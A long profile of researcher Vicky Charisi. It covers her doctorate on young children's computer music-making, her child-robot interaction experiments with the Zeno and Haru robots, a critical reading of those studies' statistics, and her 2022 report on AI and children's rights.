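# Vicky Charisi: a career in research on children, robots and AI policy

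## From music teaching to a doctorate on how young children make music

Vicky (Vasiliki) Charisi studies how robots and artificial intelligence affect children's development. She is a research scientist at the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology (SMART), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research centre in Singapore. Before that she spent six years at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the in-house science service that supplies evidence for EU policy. She trained as a musicologist in Athens and taught music in schools for eight years before moving into research.

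Much of her work is in child-robot interaction, the study of how children behave with, learn from and relate to robots, and of how designers should build such robots. Most of these are social robots, which are built to communicate with people through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. An example is a small humanoid that turns to a child, asks a question and nods at the answer.

The table lists her posts in order. The dates come from her employers' and hosts' profiles of her, chiefly MIT's *Vasiliki Charisi* and the Berkman Klein Center's *Vicky Charisi*.

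| Dates | Post |
|--|--|
| Eight years, before research | Music specialist in primary and secondary schools |
| Until 2018 | Research associate, University of Twente, the Netherlands |
| 2018–2024 | Research scientist, later styled scientific officer, Joint Research Centre |
| From 2024 | Fellow, Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society |
| By 2026 | Research scientist, SMART |

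The last two posts overlap, since MIT lists the Harvard fellowship as current. The profiles give no starting date for Twente or for Singapore.

### Degrees, and the question of when the doctorate ended

Both of Charisi's first degrees are from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens. The bachelor's was in musicology. The master's was in instructional design, didactics and evaluation, which is roughly the study of how to plan teaching, how to do it and how to tell whether it worked. The school years came next to these rather than after a research career: an older biography, iMerc's *Vicky Charisi*, puts all eight of them before her first academic job. (iMerc is the International Music Education Research Centre at the UCL Institute of Education in London.)

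She did her doctoral work at the same institute, under the working title "Music-Making in Digital Environments: Processes and Interactions in Early Childhood". Her supervisors were Graham Welch and Evangelos Himonides. Himonides held the University of London's first lectureship in music technology education, according to iMerc's *Evangelos Himonides*. His research ranges from the perception of sound to human-computer interaction and special education, so a thesis about small children composing on computers was a reasonable fit.

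She finished her doctorate in 2025. In its November newsletter that year, iMerc (2025) congratulated her and two other candidates on having recently passed the viva, the oral examination that decides a British doctorate. By then the thesis had a new title, "Digital Music-Making Processes and Interactions in Early Childhood", with a subtitle that included the phrase "micro-behavioural framework". Several biographies from her early years at the JRC call her a former "postdoctoral" researcher at Twente, which, read literally, puts the doctorate before 2018. That cannot be right, because her speaker page for a 2023 event of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, OECD's *Vasiliki Charisi*, still described her as "currently finalizing" the thesis.

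No repository record of the thesis has turned up under the working title, and iMerc gave no day for the examination, so the exact date of the degree is unknown. The viva almost certainly took place in 2025, some seven years after Charisi left Twente, so she would have worked at Twente and the JRC while the thesis was still unfinished. "Postdoctoral" may have described the grade of her job at Twente, or just followed the habit of calling any fixed-term research post a postdoc. The older iMerc biography uses "research associate", which is the safer term.

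### The 2018 study of children making music

The best public source on the subject of the doctorate is probably a conference paper, *Novelty-based cognitive processes in unstructured music-making settings in early childhood* (Charisi, Liem and Gómez, 2018). The three researchers followed a group of children who made music on computers over several weeks. Cynthia Liem works on multimedia computing at Delft University of Technology. Emilia Gómez led HUMAINT, the JRC team on AI and human behaviour that Charisi had just joined.

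This paper probably reports the doctoral study, or part of it, because it matches every detail of the older iMerc biography's description of the thesis as a repeated-session study of five-year-olds making music together on computers. Charisi listed both her UCL and JRC affiliations, thanked Himonides and Welch for their guidance, and named the Greek State Scholarship Foundation as a funder. The paper's unit of analysis is the "micro-behaviour", a word that also appears in the final title of the thesis.

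Microgenetic analysis is a way of studying how children's skills develop. Testing children at four and again at six can show that they improved, but not how. In a microgenetic study, the researcher picks a period in which a skill is changing fast, observes often enough to catch the changes as they happen, and then goes through the record act by act to infer what the child was thinking or trying to do. Coding in such detail is slow, so the samples tend to be small.

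Charisi and colleagues paired the method with the psychologist Robert Siegler's "overlapping waves" account of development. On this account, a child has several strategies available at once, and experience changes how often the child uses each. This differs from the familiar picture of development as a staircase, in which a child does a thing one way until a better way replaces it. In Siegler's account, a new strategy becomes more common before the old one has gone, and an old one can return when the child meets something unfamiliar in the task.

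Their choice of setting drew on Seymour Papert's idea that children learn by building things and getting feedback from what they build, and on the work of Jeanne Bamberger, who applied similar thinking to music. Bamberger held that digital tools give children extra ways to approach music by letting them see a sound as well as hear it. So the children worked with two programs that represent sound graphically: the Reactable, an instrument designed for a tabletop on which players combine objects that stand for sounds, and Sibelius Groovy, composing software for young children.

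Sixteen children took part, but technical problems left the study with 12, six of them girls. These 12 were between 53 and 79 months old, with a mean age of 69 months, or about five and three-quarter years. None had formal musical training or had made music on a computer before. They came in pairs to a public school's computer lab once a week for up to eight weeks. Their only instruction was to make pieces of music freely, and they could choose either tool and stop when they liked. An adult stayed in the room but did not teach.

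The recordings cover 69 sessions and almost 1,800 minutes. Eight pairs meeting once a week for eight weeks would make only 64 sessions, so the figure probably counts each child's attendance separately. Charisi and colleagues coded 7,063 actions from the video, about four per minute. They developed their coding scheme from Sounds of Intent, a framework that Welch, Himonides and others had created to describe musical behaviour in children with complex needs. They first piloted the scheme with four children.

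The paper deals with 13 kinds of action. Six are cognitive, and they run roughly from simple to complex:

- spontaneous actions, the random use of sounds without continuity
- exploratory actions, in which the child tries out a particular musical feature on purpose
- assessment, a spoken comment on what the child has just chosen
- reasoning, an explanation of a choice
- deliberate actions, an explicit musical selection after repeated earlier trials
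- planning, in which the child tells the partner what comes next

Five more are signs of emotional engagement, such as moving to the music, singing along or showing surprise. The last two are references to the graphics on the screen, in words or by pointing.

All 12 children did all six kinds of cognitive action at some point. Nine did more deliberate music-making and planning combined in their last session than in their first. The paper describes one child, participant 10, in detail. In the first session, this child began with random sounds, along with comments and explanations, then explored for a long stretch in the middle and began to plan only towards the end. In the sixth session, the child had a burst of exploration early on, started planning before the halfway point and continued almost to the end, though random play never disappeared.

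Charisi and colleagues also counted how often each type of action followed another. In participant 10's first session, deliberate actions mostly came after random or exploratory ones and seldom led back to them. In later sessions the child would plan something, go back to trying out sounds, and plan again. Tests given only before and after the sessions would miss this kind of pattern.

### How far the numbers go

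The finding that every child planned needs the fewest assumptions. The video shows untrained five-year-olds announcing a musical intention and acting on it, which is enough to establish that they can. The claims about change over time are weaker.

The rise in nine of the 12 children is only suggestive. If each child were as likely to go down as up between the first session and the last, nine or more would still go up about seven times in a hundred. The children also decided how long to stay, and the comparison appears to use counts of actions, so a longer last session could raise a child's total without any change in how the child worked. A choice counts as deliberate only "after repeated previous trials", which a child on the first day has had less chance to accumulate, so some of the movement from spontaneous to deliberate play follows from the coding scheme.

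Charisi and colleagues write that every child showed the pattern of overlapping waves, but they plot it for only one child and do not test it against an alternative such as the staircase. Some overlap is almost inevitable when there are six categories of behaviour and children are free to choose their activity.

The study also examined which kinds of action rose and fell together in frequency across the 12 children. Because the sample was so small, it discussed any correlation with a p-value below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two frequencies were unrelated. At a threshold of 0.1, about one in ten unrelated pairs will pass by chance, so the number of pairs tested matters.

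| Pairs compared | Possible pairs | Expected to pass by chance | Reported |
|--|--|--|--|
| Two cognitive actions | 15 | 1.5 | 5 |
| A cognitive action and a reference to the screen | 12 | 1.2 | 3 |
| A cognitive action and a sign of emotion | 30 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 5.7 | 18 |

One of the 18 correlations has a printed p-value of .475, which would mean it is not statistically significant. The figure is almost certainly a misprint, because a correlation of .581 among 12 children gives a p-value of about .048.

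The 18 correlations are three times as many as chance would produce, and all are positive, whereas chance alone would make about half of them negative. The pattern therefore probably has a real cause, but that cause could be mundane. A talkative child will score high on assessment, reasoning and planning, because the coders identified all three from speech. A child who stays longer will do more of everything, and although a later analysis adjusted for session length, no such adjustment is mentioned here. Either effect would produce many positive correlations without any developmental link between one action and the next. The children also worked in pairs, so what one did affected the other, and the 12 children are not fully independent cases.

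A reader also can't tell which of the 18 correlations to trust. Even the strongest, between reasoning and showing a musical preference (r = .813, p = .001), narrowly fails the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons and here requires a p-value below about .0009. The correlation that matters most to the argument, between deliberate actions and planning, is .617. With only 12 children, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .07 to .88, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

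Some pairs also overlap in meaning. Planning and anticipation correlate at .753, but the scheme defines planning as communicating the next musical choice and anticipation as talking about upcoming sounds, so a single remark by a five-year-old could easily count as either. The paper does not report how often two coders agreed.

Some claims in the discussion go beyond the results. Charisi and colleagues describe a relatively high correlation between references to the screen and both deliberate music-making and planning, and they take it as evidence that pictures of sound help children towards abstract musical thought. The results include a correlation for planning (r = .521, p = .082) but none for deliberate music-making. They also describe a strong general link between emotional and cognitive engagement, yet neither exploratory nor deliberate actions correlated with any of the five signs of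 emotion at the chosen threshold. Most of the correlations with signs of emotion involved body movement, which was associated with random play, assessment, reasoning and planning.

The study had no control group. Over two months children grow older and get used to the room, the adult, the partner and the software. A comparison group with other tools, or with the same tools and a teacher, might have separated some of these influences. The paper says the study was "intentionally not designed to be a well-controlled experiment". Its aim was to see what children do of their own accord, and assigning tasks would have prevented this. This is a fair defence of the method, and the paper calls its evidence on young children's ability to compose "initial indications". But this defence does not justify the stronger causal claim elsewhere in the paper that the visual tools have a "catalytic role" in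 producing new strategies.

Liem, Gómez and Charisi next planned to simulate an artificial agent that discovers more and more complex musical patterns out of curiosity. They wanted to use such models to work out when a machine should step in to help a child and when it should leave the child alone. They had coded actions but not the music itself, so they also planned to go back to the recordings and find out which sounds had set off a child's longer explorations. They wrote that the eventual helper might be an app or a social robot. Charisi already knew something about social robots, having come to the JRC from a robotics job at Twente.

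## Robots as learning partners: research at the University of Twente

At Twente, Charisi worked in the Human Media Interaction group, part of the faculty of electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science. She was there by 2015, when *Towards a Child-Robot Symbiotic Co-Development*, a paper she wrote with Davison and colleagues, listed the group as her affiliation. She had left by mid-2018.

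She worked there on three EU projects. EASEL (Expressive Agents for Symbiotic Education and Learning) was about robots that help children learn. SQUIRREL dealt with robots and play. DE-ENIGMA developed a robot-assisted programme to teach autistic children aged 5 to 12 about emotions.

Her closest collaborators were Daniel Davison, a computer scientist writing a doctorate on classroom robots, and Vanessa Evers, his supervising professor. Dennis Reidsma worked in the same group. Frances Wijnen and Jan van der Meij came from ELAN, the university's teacher-training institute. Another Twente colleague, Cristina Zaga, led an experiment in which children solved a tangram puzzle better with a robot that behaved like a classmate than with one that behaved like a tutor, as Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues (2024) describe in their review *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction*.

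Charisi led papers on theory and measurement, while others led the classroom experiments. The table draws on the papers and the publication list in the University of Twente's *Daniel Davison*.

| Year | Subject | First author | Charisi's place |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2015 | Theory of child-robot learning | Charisi | 1st of 8 |
| 2016 | Overview of EASEL | Reidsma | 2nd of 20 |
| 2017 | Measuring how children see robots | Charisi | 1st of 5 |
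| 2018 | An emotion game for autistic children | Bob Schadenberg | 8th of 14 |
| 2019 | Explaining one's reasoning to a robot | Wijnen | 5th of 6 |
| 2020 | Four months with a robot in school | Davison | 3rd of 6 |
| 2021 | Robot praise and children's mindset | Davison | 3rd of 6 |

### Inquiry learning and the balance beam

EASEL joined Twente with the University of Sheffield, the University of Pisa and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Twente's part centred on inquiry learning, in which children work out a principle by running small experiments instead of hearing it from a teacher. The principle was the moment of force, which on a seesaw is an object's weight multiplied by its distance from the middle. The side with the greater moment goes down, and a pot on the first peg balances a pot half as heavy on the second peg of the other side.

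The children had a wooden beam with three pegs on each arm, two heavy pots, two light ones and a pair of wooden blocks. Davison, Wijnen and colleagues (2019), in *Designing a Social Robot to Support Children’s Inquiry Learning*, set out the task in five steps:

1. Preparation: the child props up both arms with the blocks and puts pots on the pegs that the instructions name.
2. Hypothesis: the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level.
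3. Experiment: the child takes the blocks away.
4. Observation: the child describes what the beam did and compares it with the prediction.
5. Conclusion: the child explains why it happened.

Before designing the robot's behaviour, the team filmed 22 Montessori pupils aged 6 to 9 doing the task in pairs, without a robot. Charisi is not an author of this study, though its theory draws partly on her 2015 paper. Explaining was the most common kind of educational exchange, accounting for 164 of 458 instances. Instead of accepting the result, some children held the beam level by hand, perhaps as a joke, and announced that they had been right.

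The counts are rough. Agreement between the two coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.11 for the educational and collaborative exchanges. It rose to 0.77 when the team left out moments that one coder had labelled and the other had missed. The team based the robot's role on another observation, that children handled the equipment more readily than they reasoned aloud about it. Earlier research had found that children often understand material better when they explain it to someone else, and they could explain it to a robot when no teacher or classmate was free.

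### Explaining to a robot instead of a tablet

*Now We're Talking* (2019) reports an experiment Wijnen led to test the idea. Children aged 6 to 10 did the balance-beam task with a computer system that prompted them to explain their thinking. One group talked to a tablet, while the other had the same system plus Zeno, a small humanoid robot whose face can smile, frown and gasp.

Davison and colleagues describe a double role for Zeno. The robot could guide the child through the steps of an experiment, but it said that it knew nothing about balance and was curious about it. It looked at the child when it asked a question, and it responded with encouragement to every explanation, right or wrong. The conversation was only partly automatic, because a hidden operator followed the child's progress and triggered the robot's scripted responses, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz".

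According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, children who worked with Zeno talked for longer when explaining, made more relevant statements about the task and drew more logical links between the relevant facts. These results are not independent, since a child who talks for longer has more chances to say something relevant, but at least some of the extra talk was relevant to the task.

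The abstract links this advantage to moments when children made observations. The designers' main goal was to elicit hypotheses and conclusions, which require the most reasoning from children, so the robot may have helped less with that goal.

The children who worked with the robot gave better explanations, but the experiment does not show that they learned more. The abstract contains no learning score, only the statement that explaining "is associated with deeper learning". The University of Twente's *Primary school children benefit from learning with a social robot* went further and treated the fuller explanations as a sign that the children had understood the subject better. That does not follow, because a child may understand how a beam balances and see no reason to explain it to a tablet. To find out whether the children learned more, the researchers would have needed to test both groups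 afterwards on new balance problems.

Other EASEL experiments did measure learning. In *The EASEL Project*, Reidsma, Charisi and colleagues (2016) reported that children improved on a test after working with a robot, but the gain did not differ significantly between a robot that acted as a tutor and one that acted as a peer, or between different ways of programming its gaze. Those experiments only compared robots with other robots, so they don't show whether children learn more with a robot than with a tablet.

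It is also unclear what made the children talk. Wijnen stressed that the task and the interactions were the same in both groups. But in the plan that Charisi and colleagues published in 2015, the children were to be told that the robot came from another planet and that its teacher had sent it to study balance on Earth. The tablet had no story, and children in that group did the task as ordinary schoolwork. If the final experiment kept this difference, the story may have caused some of the effect. A tablet showing a curious cartoon alien would have been a useful third condition.

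### Four months in the classroom

The next version of Zeno had to work without a researcher in the room. Between December 2016 and May 2017, Davison's team left the equipment in ordinary classrooms, where children could use it whenever their lessons allowed. A child put on headphones, scanned a personal badge and did up to four assignments. Sensors in the beam recorded where the pots were. After six or seven weeks, the team replaced the beam with a pair of adjustable ramps for racing balls and left the ramps there for another eight to ten weeks.

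For the sake of reliability, the robot no longer asked children to explain themselves aloud. Instead, they picked their predictions and conclusions from a list on the tablet. The long deployment therefore left out the activity in which the robot had shown an advantage. Teachers also wanted quiet, and Zeno's arm and leg motors were noisy, so it moved only its face, eyes, neck and torso. Some children were disappointed that it couldn't walk.

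The team used the deployment to test the use of praise. Psychologists distinguish a "growth mindset", the belief that effort can improve ability, from a "fixed mindset", the belief that ability is innate and can hardly be changed. The system praised effort rather than cleverness. If a child found an assignment easy, got it right and then asked for an easier one, the system suggested that the child would learn more from a harder one.

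Before and after, the children rated how much they agreed with statements about learning, for example, that hard work makes a person smarter. The scores below are averages for growth mindset on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Group | Children | Before | After |
|--|--|--|--|
| Praise from the robot | 20 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| The same praise through headphones, no robot | 24 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| No robot and no praise | 17 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

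The rise in the robot group was statistically significant (p = .0014), and the rise in the headphones group was not. However, the hypothesis was that one group would improve more than the other, and the direct test of that, the interaction between group and time, was not significant. A change can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two changes differing reliably. The team interpreted the result as showing that the robot made the praise work, but acknowledged that it did not necessarily show that the robot had caused the increase. Scores for fixed mindset did not differ between the groups.

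Each condition also took place in a single classroom, so a teacher who talked a lot about effort that winter could have produced the same pattern. The robot and headphones groups were at two sites of the same Montessori school, but the 17 children without praise attended a different school with a different teaching method, which makes them a weak baseline. Starting scores were already 3.2 to 3.5 out of 4, so few of the children had much need of a better mindset. The result is a reason to run a larger trial with many classrooms, randomly choosing which of them get a robot.

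### Did the interest last?

Davison told the University of Twente (2021) that children kept returning to the robot throughout the four months, even after the novelty had worn off. However, they returned less often. Children started 260 sessions with the beam and 195 with the ramps, although the ramps stayed longer, so the rate fell from about 40 sessions a week to about 22. They did just under three assignments per session with both.

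Boredom is only one possible reason for the fall. School holidays interrupted the study, the ramp assignments could take longer, and most children had reached the top level of each task at some point and may have had little left to do. But the ramps were introduced as a new toy halfway through, which should have revived interest. The totals also appear to combine all three classrooms, including the two without a robot, so they cannot show that Zeno brought the children back. Testing that would require comparing weekly visits in the robot classroom with those in the other two.

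Later work suggests the same. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families generally used a home robot less as the novelty faded, though use of the core activities held up better than use of the jokes and dances. A robot probably needs something worthwhile to do once it is no longer exciting.

Long school trials are still fairly rare and small. *ABii at School* followed 24 pupils in two American classrooms as they used a commercial learning robot, first for eight weeks directed by researchers and then for five months directed by their teachers. Its findings are about how pupils and teachers experienced the robot. In *Teachable Robots for Education*, Tarakli (2025) took up the idea of a robot that knows less than the child. In a large study, primary pupils taught a robot by giving it feedback and watched its progress.

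In their 2024 review, Rudenko and colleagues noted that robots seem to fit naturally into young children's lives but that their potential in education, healthcare and the home "has yet to be proven in reality". About half of the studies they surveyed gave each child a single session, which is too short to distinguish a lasting benefit from the excitement of meeting a robot. Davison and colleagues also cite evidence that a very sociable robot can harm learning in tutoring situations where children are easily distracted. The case that robots get children talking and trying is therefore stronger than the case that they teach better than cheaper technology.

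### Robots for autistic pupils

DE-ENIGMA used Zeno too, but always with an adult present. Many autistic children find unpredictable people hard to deal with, and a programmer can make a robot behave the same way every time. Schadenberg, another doctoral researcher at Twente, took the robot to special schools in the Netherlands, the UK and Serbia, where it assisted a teacher or therapist. The children paid significantly more attention to their tasks when the robot behaved predictably, according to the University of Twente. They also differed widely in how they interacted with it, so a single programme is unlikely to suit them all. Charisi was an author of an earlier conference poster about a game in which the robot and child mirrored facial expressions, but not of the predictability study.

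The project's researchers also interviewed more than 40 autism educators in the UK and Serbia, and Charisi, Alcorn and colleagues (2018) summarised the interviews in *The Near Future of Children’s Robotics*. Alyssa Alcorn worked on DE-ENIGMA at the UCL Institute of Education. The educators were very open to humanoid robots in school and optimistic about what the robots might do there. Charisi and Alcorn concluded that educators should help design such robots from the start.

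Optimism about an idea is weak evidence that it will work, and people who agree to be interviewed about robots may like them more than their colleagues do. The same paper mentions that teachers elsewhere had begun to worry about privacy and about how robots might affect children's development. *A social robot in a school for autistic children* cites earlier findings that special schools seldom use robots because the robots cost too much or are hard to get, are difficult to operate, and offer too few activities.

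### Judging a robot by the child's development

The 2015 paper contains the theory behind much of this work. Charisi and colleagues borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes an association between different species. For them, a child and a robot interact symbiotically when they work towards a common goal and each adapts to the other. The robot might act as a tutor when the child is stuck and as a fellow learner when the child is doing well.

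They took their standard of success from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learning happens in the gap between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. A good robot partner would give help that fits this gap and adapt as the child progressed. By this standard, a robot succeeds when the child can do something that was previously out of reach, not merely when children like it or it performs its script without a fault.

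The Zeno studies did not meet this standard. They measured explanations, attitudes and visits, and their robots were only partly symbiotic. Davison and colleagues had drawn up 14 design guidelines but left several of those closest to the 2015 theory out of all four of their systems. No version of the robot discussed its own goals with the child or let the child direct its actions.

Charisi's contribution to measurement was a tool for finding out what young children think a robot is. The team developed it for EASEL and SQUIRREL and tried it out on three robots. An adult interviews the child about the robot and then lays out pictures of, for instance, a friend, a teacher, a pet, a car and a laptop. The child picks the pictures that match the robot best and those that don't match it, and explains each choice. The explanations matter more than the picks, because two children may choose the pet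 for different reasons, one because the robot is friendly and the other because it does as it is told. The tool can help researchers see whether a child treats a robot as a companion or a machine, but it doesn't measure whether the robot is good for the child.

Charisi helped take the developmental argument to other researchers in workshops in 2017 and 2018. She was the main contact for the 2018 workshop, which was part of a conference on interaction design and children in Trondheim, Norway. In their proposal, Charisi and colleagues wrote that engineers, psychologists and educators were all studying children and robots, but that the field was fragmented and had no conference or journal of its own. They wanted theories of child development to inform the work, and children and teachers to take part in design. They also warned that hackers had already exposed weaknesses in internet-connected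 toys, and that further incidents could turn the public's enthusiasm into rejection. They listed children's privacy, dignity and rights as users of technology among the issues still to be addressed. By then, Charisi had joined an institution whose job was to advise on such issues.

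## At the Joint Research Centre: experiments with robots and a report on children's rights

The JRC does not make policy, and its Science for Policy reports carry a notice that they do not state the Commission's position. Charisi spent her six years there at the Seville site, in HUMAINT ("Human behaviour and machine intelligence").

HUMAINT started in 2018 as Emilia Gómez's project at the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which teamed JRC staff with outside researchers. It opened in March with a two-day workshop in Barcelona. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, the aim was to plan research on how algorithms affect people's thinking and decisions. The project has since become an established team. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* lists the long-term impact of algorithms on children among the team's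 research subjects.

In *HUMAINT*, Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) say the team combines behavioural studies, machine learning and statistics. Charisi's work on the team focused on children. She ran experiments with robots, worked on a pilot for UNICEF and was first author of a report on children's rights.

### A robot that waits to be asked

In most earlier experiments, the robot intervened at fixed points whether or not the child wanted help. *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (Charisi, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether children do better if they decide when the robot intervenes.

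The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *d* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, which is seven moves for three disks and 127 for seven. At some points the right move takes a disk away from the target peg, so the child has to resist a move that looks like progress.

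The robot was Haru, a tabletop machine from the Honda Research Institute Japan with small screens for eyes. It suggested a move by showing the colour of a disk and the number of a peg, and did not speak. A hidden operator controlled it, though the researchers had told the children this beforehand.

Twenty children aged 6 to 11 took part at a summer camp in a Spanish primary school. Each had four sessions of 10 to 15 minutes within a week, the first and last alone and the middle two with Haru. For the sessions with Haru, the team split the children into two groups of ten. In the turn-taking group, the robot commented on each move the child made and then suggested the best next one. In the voluntary group, it helped only when the child asked aloud or pressed a button.

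The researchers scored each attempt by dividing the number of wasted moves by the minimum number needed. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the child took twice as many moves as necessary. These are the average scores from the last session, when Haru was gone.

| Disks | Turn-taking group | Voluntary group |
|--|--|--|
| 4 | no attempts | 0.60 (1 attempt) |
| 5 | 3.52 (2 attempts) | 1.00 (2 attempts) |
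| 6 | 1.78 (4 attempts) | 2.55 (2 attempts) |
| 7 | 1.59 (5 attempts) | 1.15 (4 attempts) |

Overall the voluntary group did better, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .038). But the result comes from 20 attempts at towers of different heights, and with six disks the voluntary group did worse. Six of its ten children had not completed the first session, so nobody can check whether the two groups were equally good at the puzzle to start with.

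There is also no clear evidence that the children as a whole improved. The difference between the first and last sessions was not significant (p = .286). Charisi and colleagues interpret a rise in the median score as a sign of learning, but on their scale a higher score means more wasted moves. The median most likely rose because children chose taller towers at the end of the week. Individual scores fell by 0.33 on average, but that figure can include at most four children from the voluntary group.

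Even if the advantage is real, asking for help may not have caused it. Children in the voluntary group made more of their own moves and mistakes because the robot rarely intervened. A third group that practised without a robot might have done just as well. Because the experiment had no such group, it can suggest that constant prompting is a poor way to teach this puzzle, but not that an on-demand robot is a good one.

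The case of "Sophie", an eight-year-old in the turn-taking group, illustrates the trouble with prompting. With Haru, she solved the five-disk tower in the fewest possible moves, but most of that performance came from the robot. Alone in the last session, she repeatedly strayed from the shortest route and made the counter-intuitive move at only four of the eight points that required it. She still did better than in her first session, when she had missed such points on a four-disk tower.

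Younger children tended to ask for help more often, even though their towers were smaller. Nine of the ten children in the voluntary group asked at least once. The three who asked most wasted the fewest moves, which was almost guaranteed because every request produced the best next move.

### A robot that makes mistakes

The next experiment was larger, and Haru ran without an operator. Charisi, Merino and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The Effects of Robot Cognitive Reliability and Social Positioning*, a paper for a robotics conference of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. They wanted to know how a robot changes the way two children work together. The 84 children, aged 5 to 8, solved problems in pairs, most likely with the Tower of Hanoi again. Each pair worked first without the robot, then took turns with Haru, and in the last session could choose whether to involve it.

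The team varied the robot's reliability (how good its moves were) and how it positioned itself socially towards the children. Pairs with the reliable robot performed better, while those with the unreliable one interacted more with each other about the task.

The first result is not surprising, because a partner that takes turns and plays well will improve the joint score whether or not anyone learns from it. Haru was also present in the last session, so the design could not measure what the children could do alone afterwards. The second result is more interesting, because a mistake gives two children something to discuss, and educators have long treated such discussion as a route to understanding. But more talk does not necessarily mean more learning, and here it came with worse performance. The children worked in 42 pairs, so the sample is smaller than the figure of 84 suggests.

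The researchers proposed a robot that would switch between these behaviours depending on what a pair needed. A robot that makes mistakes on purpose would need careful handling, because children can trust machines too much, which Charisi's policy work treats as a risk.

### Honda, UNICEF and children's ideas of fairness

In 2019, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, began a project with the Finnish government on AI and children's rights. It drafted guidance for governments and companies, then asked organisations to try the draft on real products. The JRC and Honda began trying it on Haru in 2020. UNICEF's *Honda Research Institute Japan & European Commission, Joint Research Centre* describes the pilot, which concentrated on two of the guidance's requirements: fairness, and explanations that children can understand.

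To find out what children meant by fairness, the team worked with 20 pupils at a high school in Tokyo and 24 at a primary school in eastern Uganda. There were four sessions:

1. an introduction to children's rights and to robots that assist people
2. fairness in everyday life
3. fairness in stories, including *Pinocchio* and a local traditional tale
4. fairness in scenes with a robot as a gate guard, learning companion, teacher or friend

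The Ugandan pupils talked mostly about physical safety and scarcity, such as having to sleep outside because a house was full. The pupils in Tokyo talked more about psychological harm, such as adults telling a child off without asking the child's reasons. UNICEF presents this difference as a lesson about culture and economic status. Age is another possible explanation, because one group came from a high school and the other from a primary school, and teenagers might worry more about being misunderstood wherever they live. With only one school in each country, the pilot cannot separate the effects of age from those of culture and economic status.

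Its effect on the robot is easier to trace. In design sessions, children said they would like to tell Haru personal stories as long as it did not pass them on. The developers added a privacy module to let children, parents and carers control such information. Children also wanted to understand what the robot was doing and why, so a second module provides explanations in simple language. Haru can tell a child which sensors and cameras it uses and offer to switch off the camera, adding that the activity can continue but the robot will no longer follow the child's movements. Its software detects people without identifying them. For long, unsupervised trials at home, the team replaced the physical robot with a tablet version, which it considered safer.

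These design changes came from things children had said, but it is less certain that they work. A child may hear that the camera is off and still not understand what the microphone records. The team also planned an online library where children could upload stories for others around the world. This is harder to reconcile with the wish for a robot that keeps secrets, unless children clearly understand which stories stay private.

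UNICEF also reports that school attendance in Uganda rose, especially among girls, because pupils were excited about the project, and that children in Tokyo became better at the Tower of Hanoi and at understanding Haru. It gives no figures for either claim. The claims are plausible, but the account is not an independent evaluation, because UNICEF prepared it with help from Charisi and Honda's Randy Gomez, who had run the pilot.

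Other laboratories have developed Haru further. A group at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, is adding soft, flexible parts to make the robot safer to touch and more expressive.

### A framework for robots and rights

In 2021 Charisi, Gomez, the robotics researcher Selma Šabanović and the legal scholar Urs Gasser wrote a framework on social robots and children's fundamental rights. Its four components are almost certainly connectivity, autonomy, embodiment and social embeddedness, since Charisi's 2022 report, citing her 2021 work, traces the risks of robots to these four characteristics.

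The division helps because each characteristic creates a different kind of problem. A connected robot can send a child's data to a remote server, where it may be kept too long or stolen by hackers. An embodied robot can move around a home and perceive things that a phone in a drawer cannot. If the robot acts autonomously, a child may rely on it too much. If it takes part in the child's social life, the child may trust it more than they should because of how it looks and behaves.

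Rights can also conflict within a single characteristic. For example, advising a child not to tell a connected robot anything sensitive protects the child's privacy but limits the child's freedom of expression. The framework can be used to sort such problems but not to estimate how often they occur, and the experiments with Haru did not measure them.

### The 2022 report

Charisi's main policy work is the Science for Policy report *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022). She and her colleagues wanted to bring researchers, policymakers and children together because they thought each group was following its own agenda. They started from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and its three broad kinds of rights: protection from harm, provision of things such as education, and participation in decisions.

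They first reviewed policies on AI and children from UN bodies, the OECD, the IEEE, the Council of Europe and the Commission. All the policies recognised children's participation as essential, but none explained how scientific evidence had shaped them.

They then reviewed research on three technologies. Recommender systems, which choose what a child sees next on a video site, can help children find material but may keep showing them similar content. Their safety filters mostly look for sexual content and can miss bullying or violence. Conversational agents such as smart speakers can help children who cannot yet write, but they often misunderstand children's speech, and some children treat them as friends and may share too much. Robots can support learning and social skills, though the report has reservations about short studies and the effect of novelty.

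The report says that social robots can effectively support problem solving, citing two of Charisi's own papers, apparently those on the two Haru experiments. Neither experiment compared children who had a robot with children who did not, so the claim is stronger than the evidence.

The workshops came last. The JRC held an online workshop for ten young people in April 2021, and a Spanish children's rights coalition sent in the results of discussions with eight teenagers. In November and December 2021, three further workshops brought together eight JRC researchers, eight outside experts and seven EU policymakers.

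### Using less AI, and asking children about it

The most distinctive proposal is "AI minimisation". European data protection law already requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Charisi and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, arguing that it should be used only where it is necessary for a valuable purpose. One reason is environmental, since data centres use a lot of energy. Another is that developers often begin with a technology and look for a use. The report recommends starting with a problem that children have and then asking whether AI is a good way to solve it.

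It also says that children should be able to refuse AI without losing opportunities. A pupil who prefers a book to an adaptive learning program should still get an equally good education. This would place a duty on schools as well as companies, and it could be expensive because a school would have to maintain two ways of teaching the same thing.

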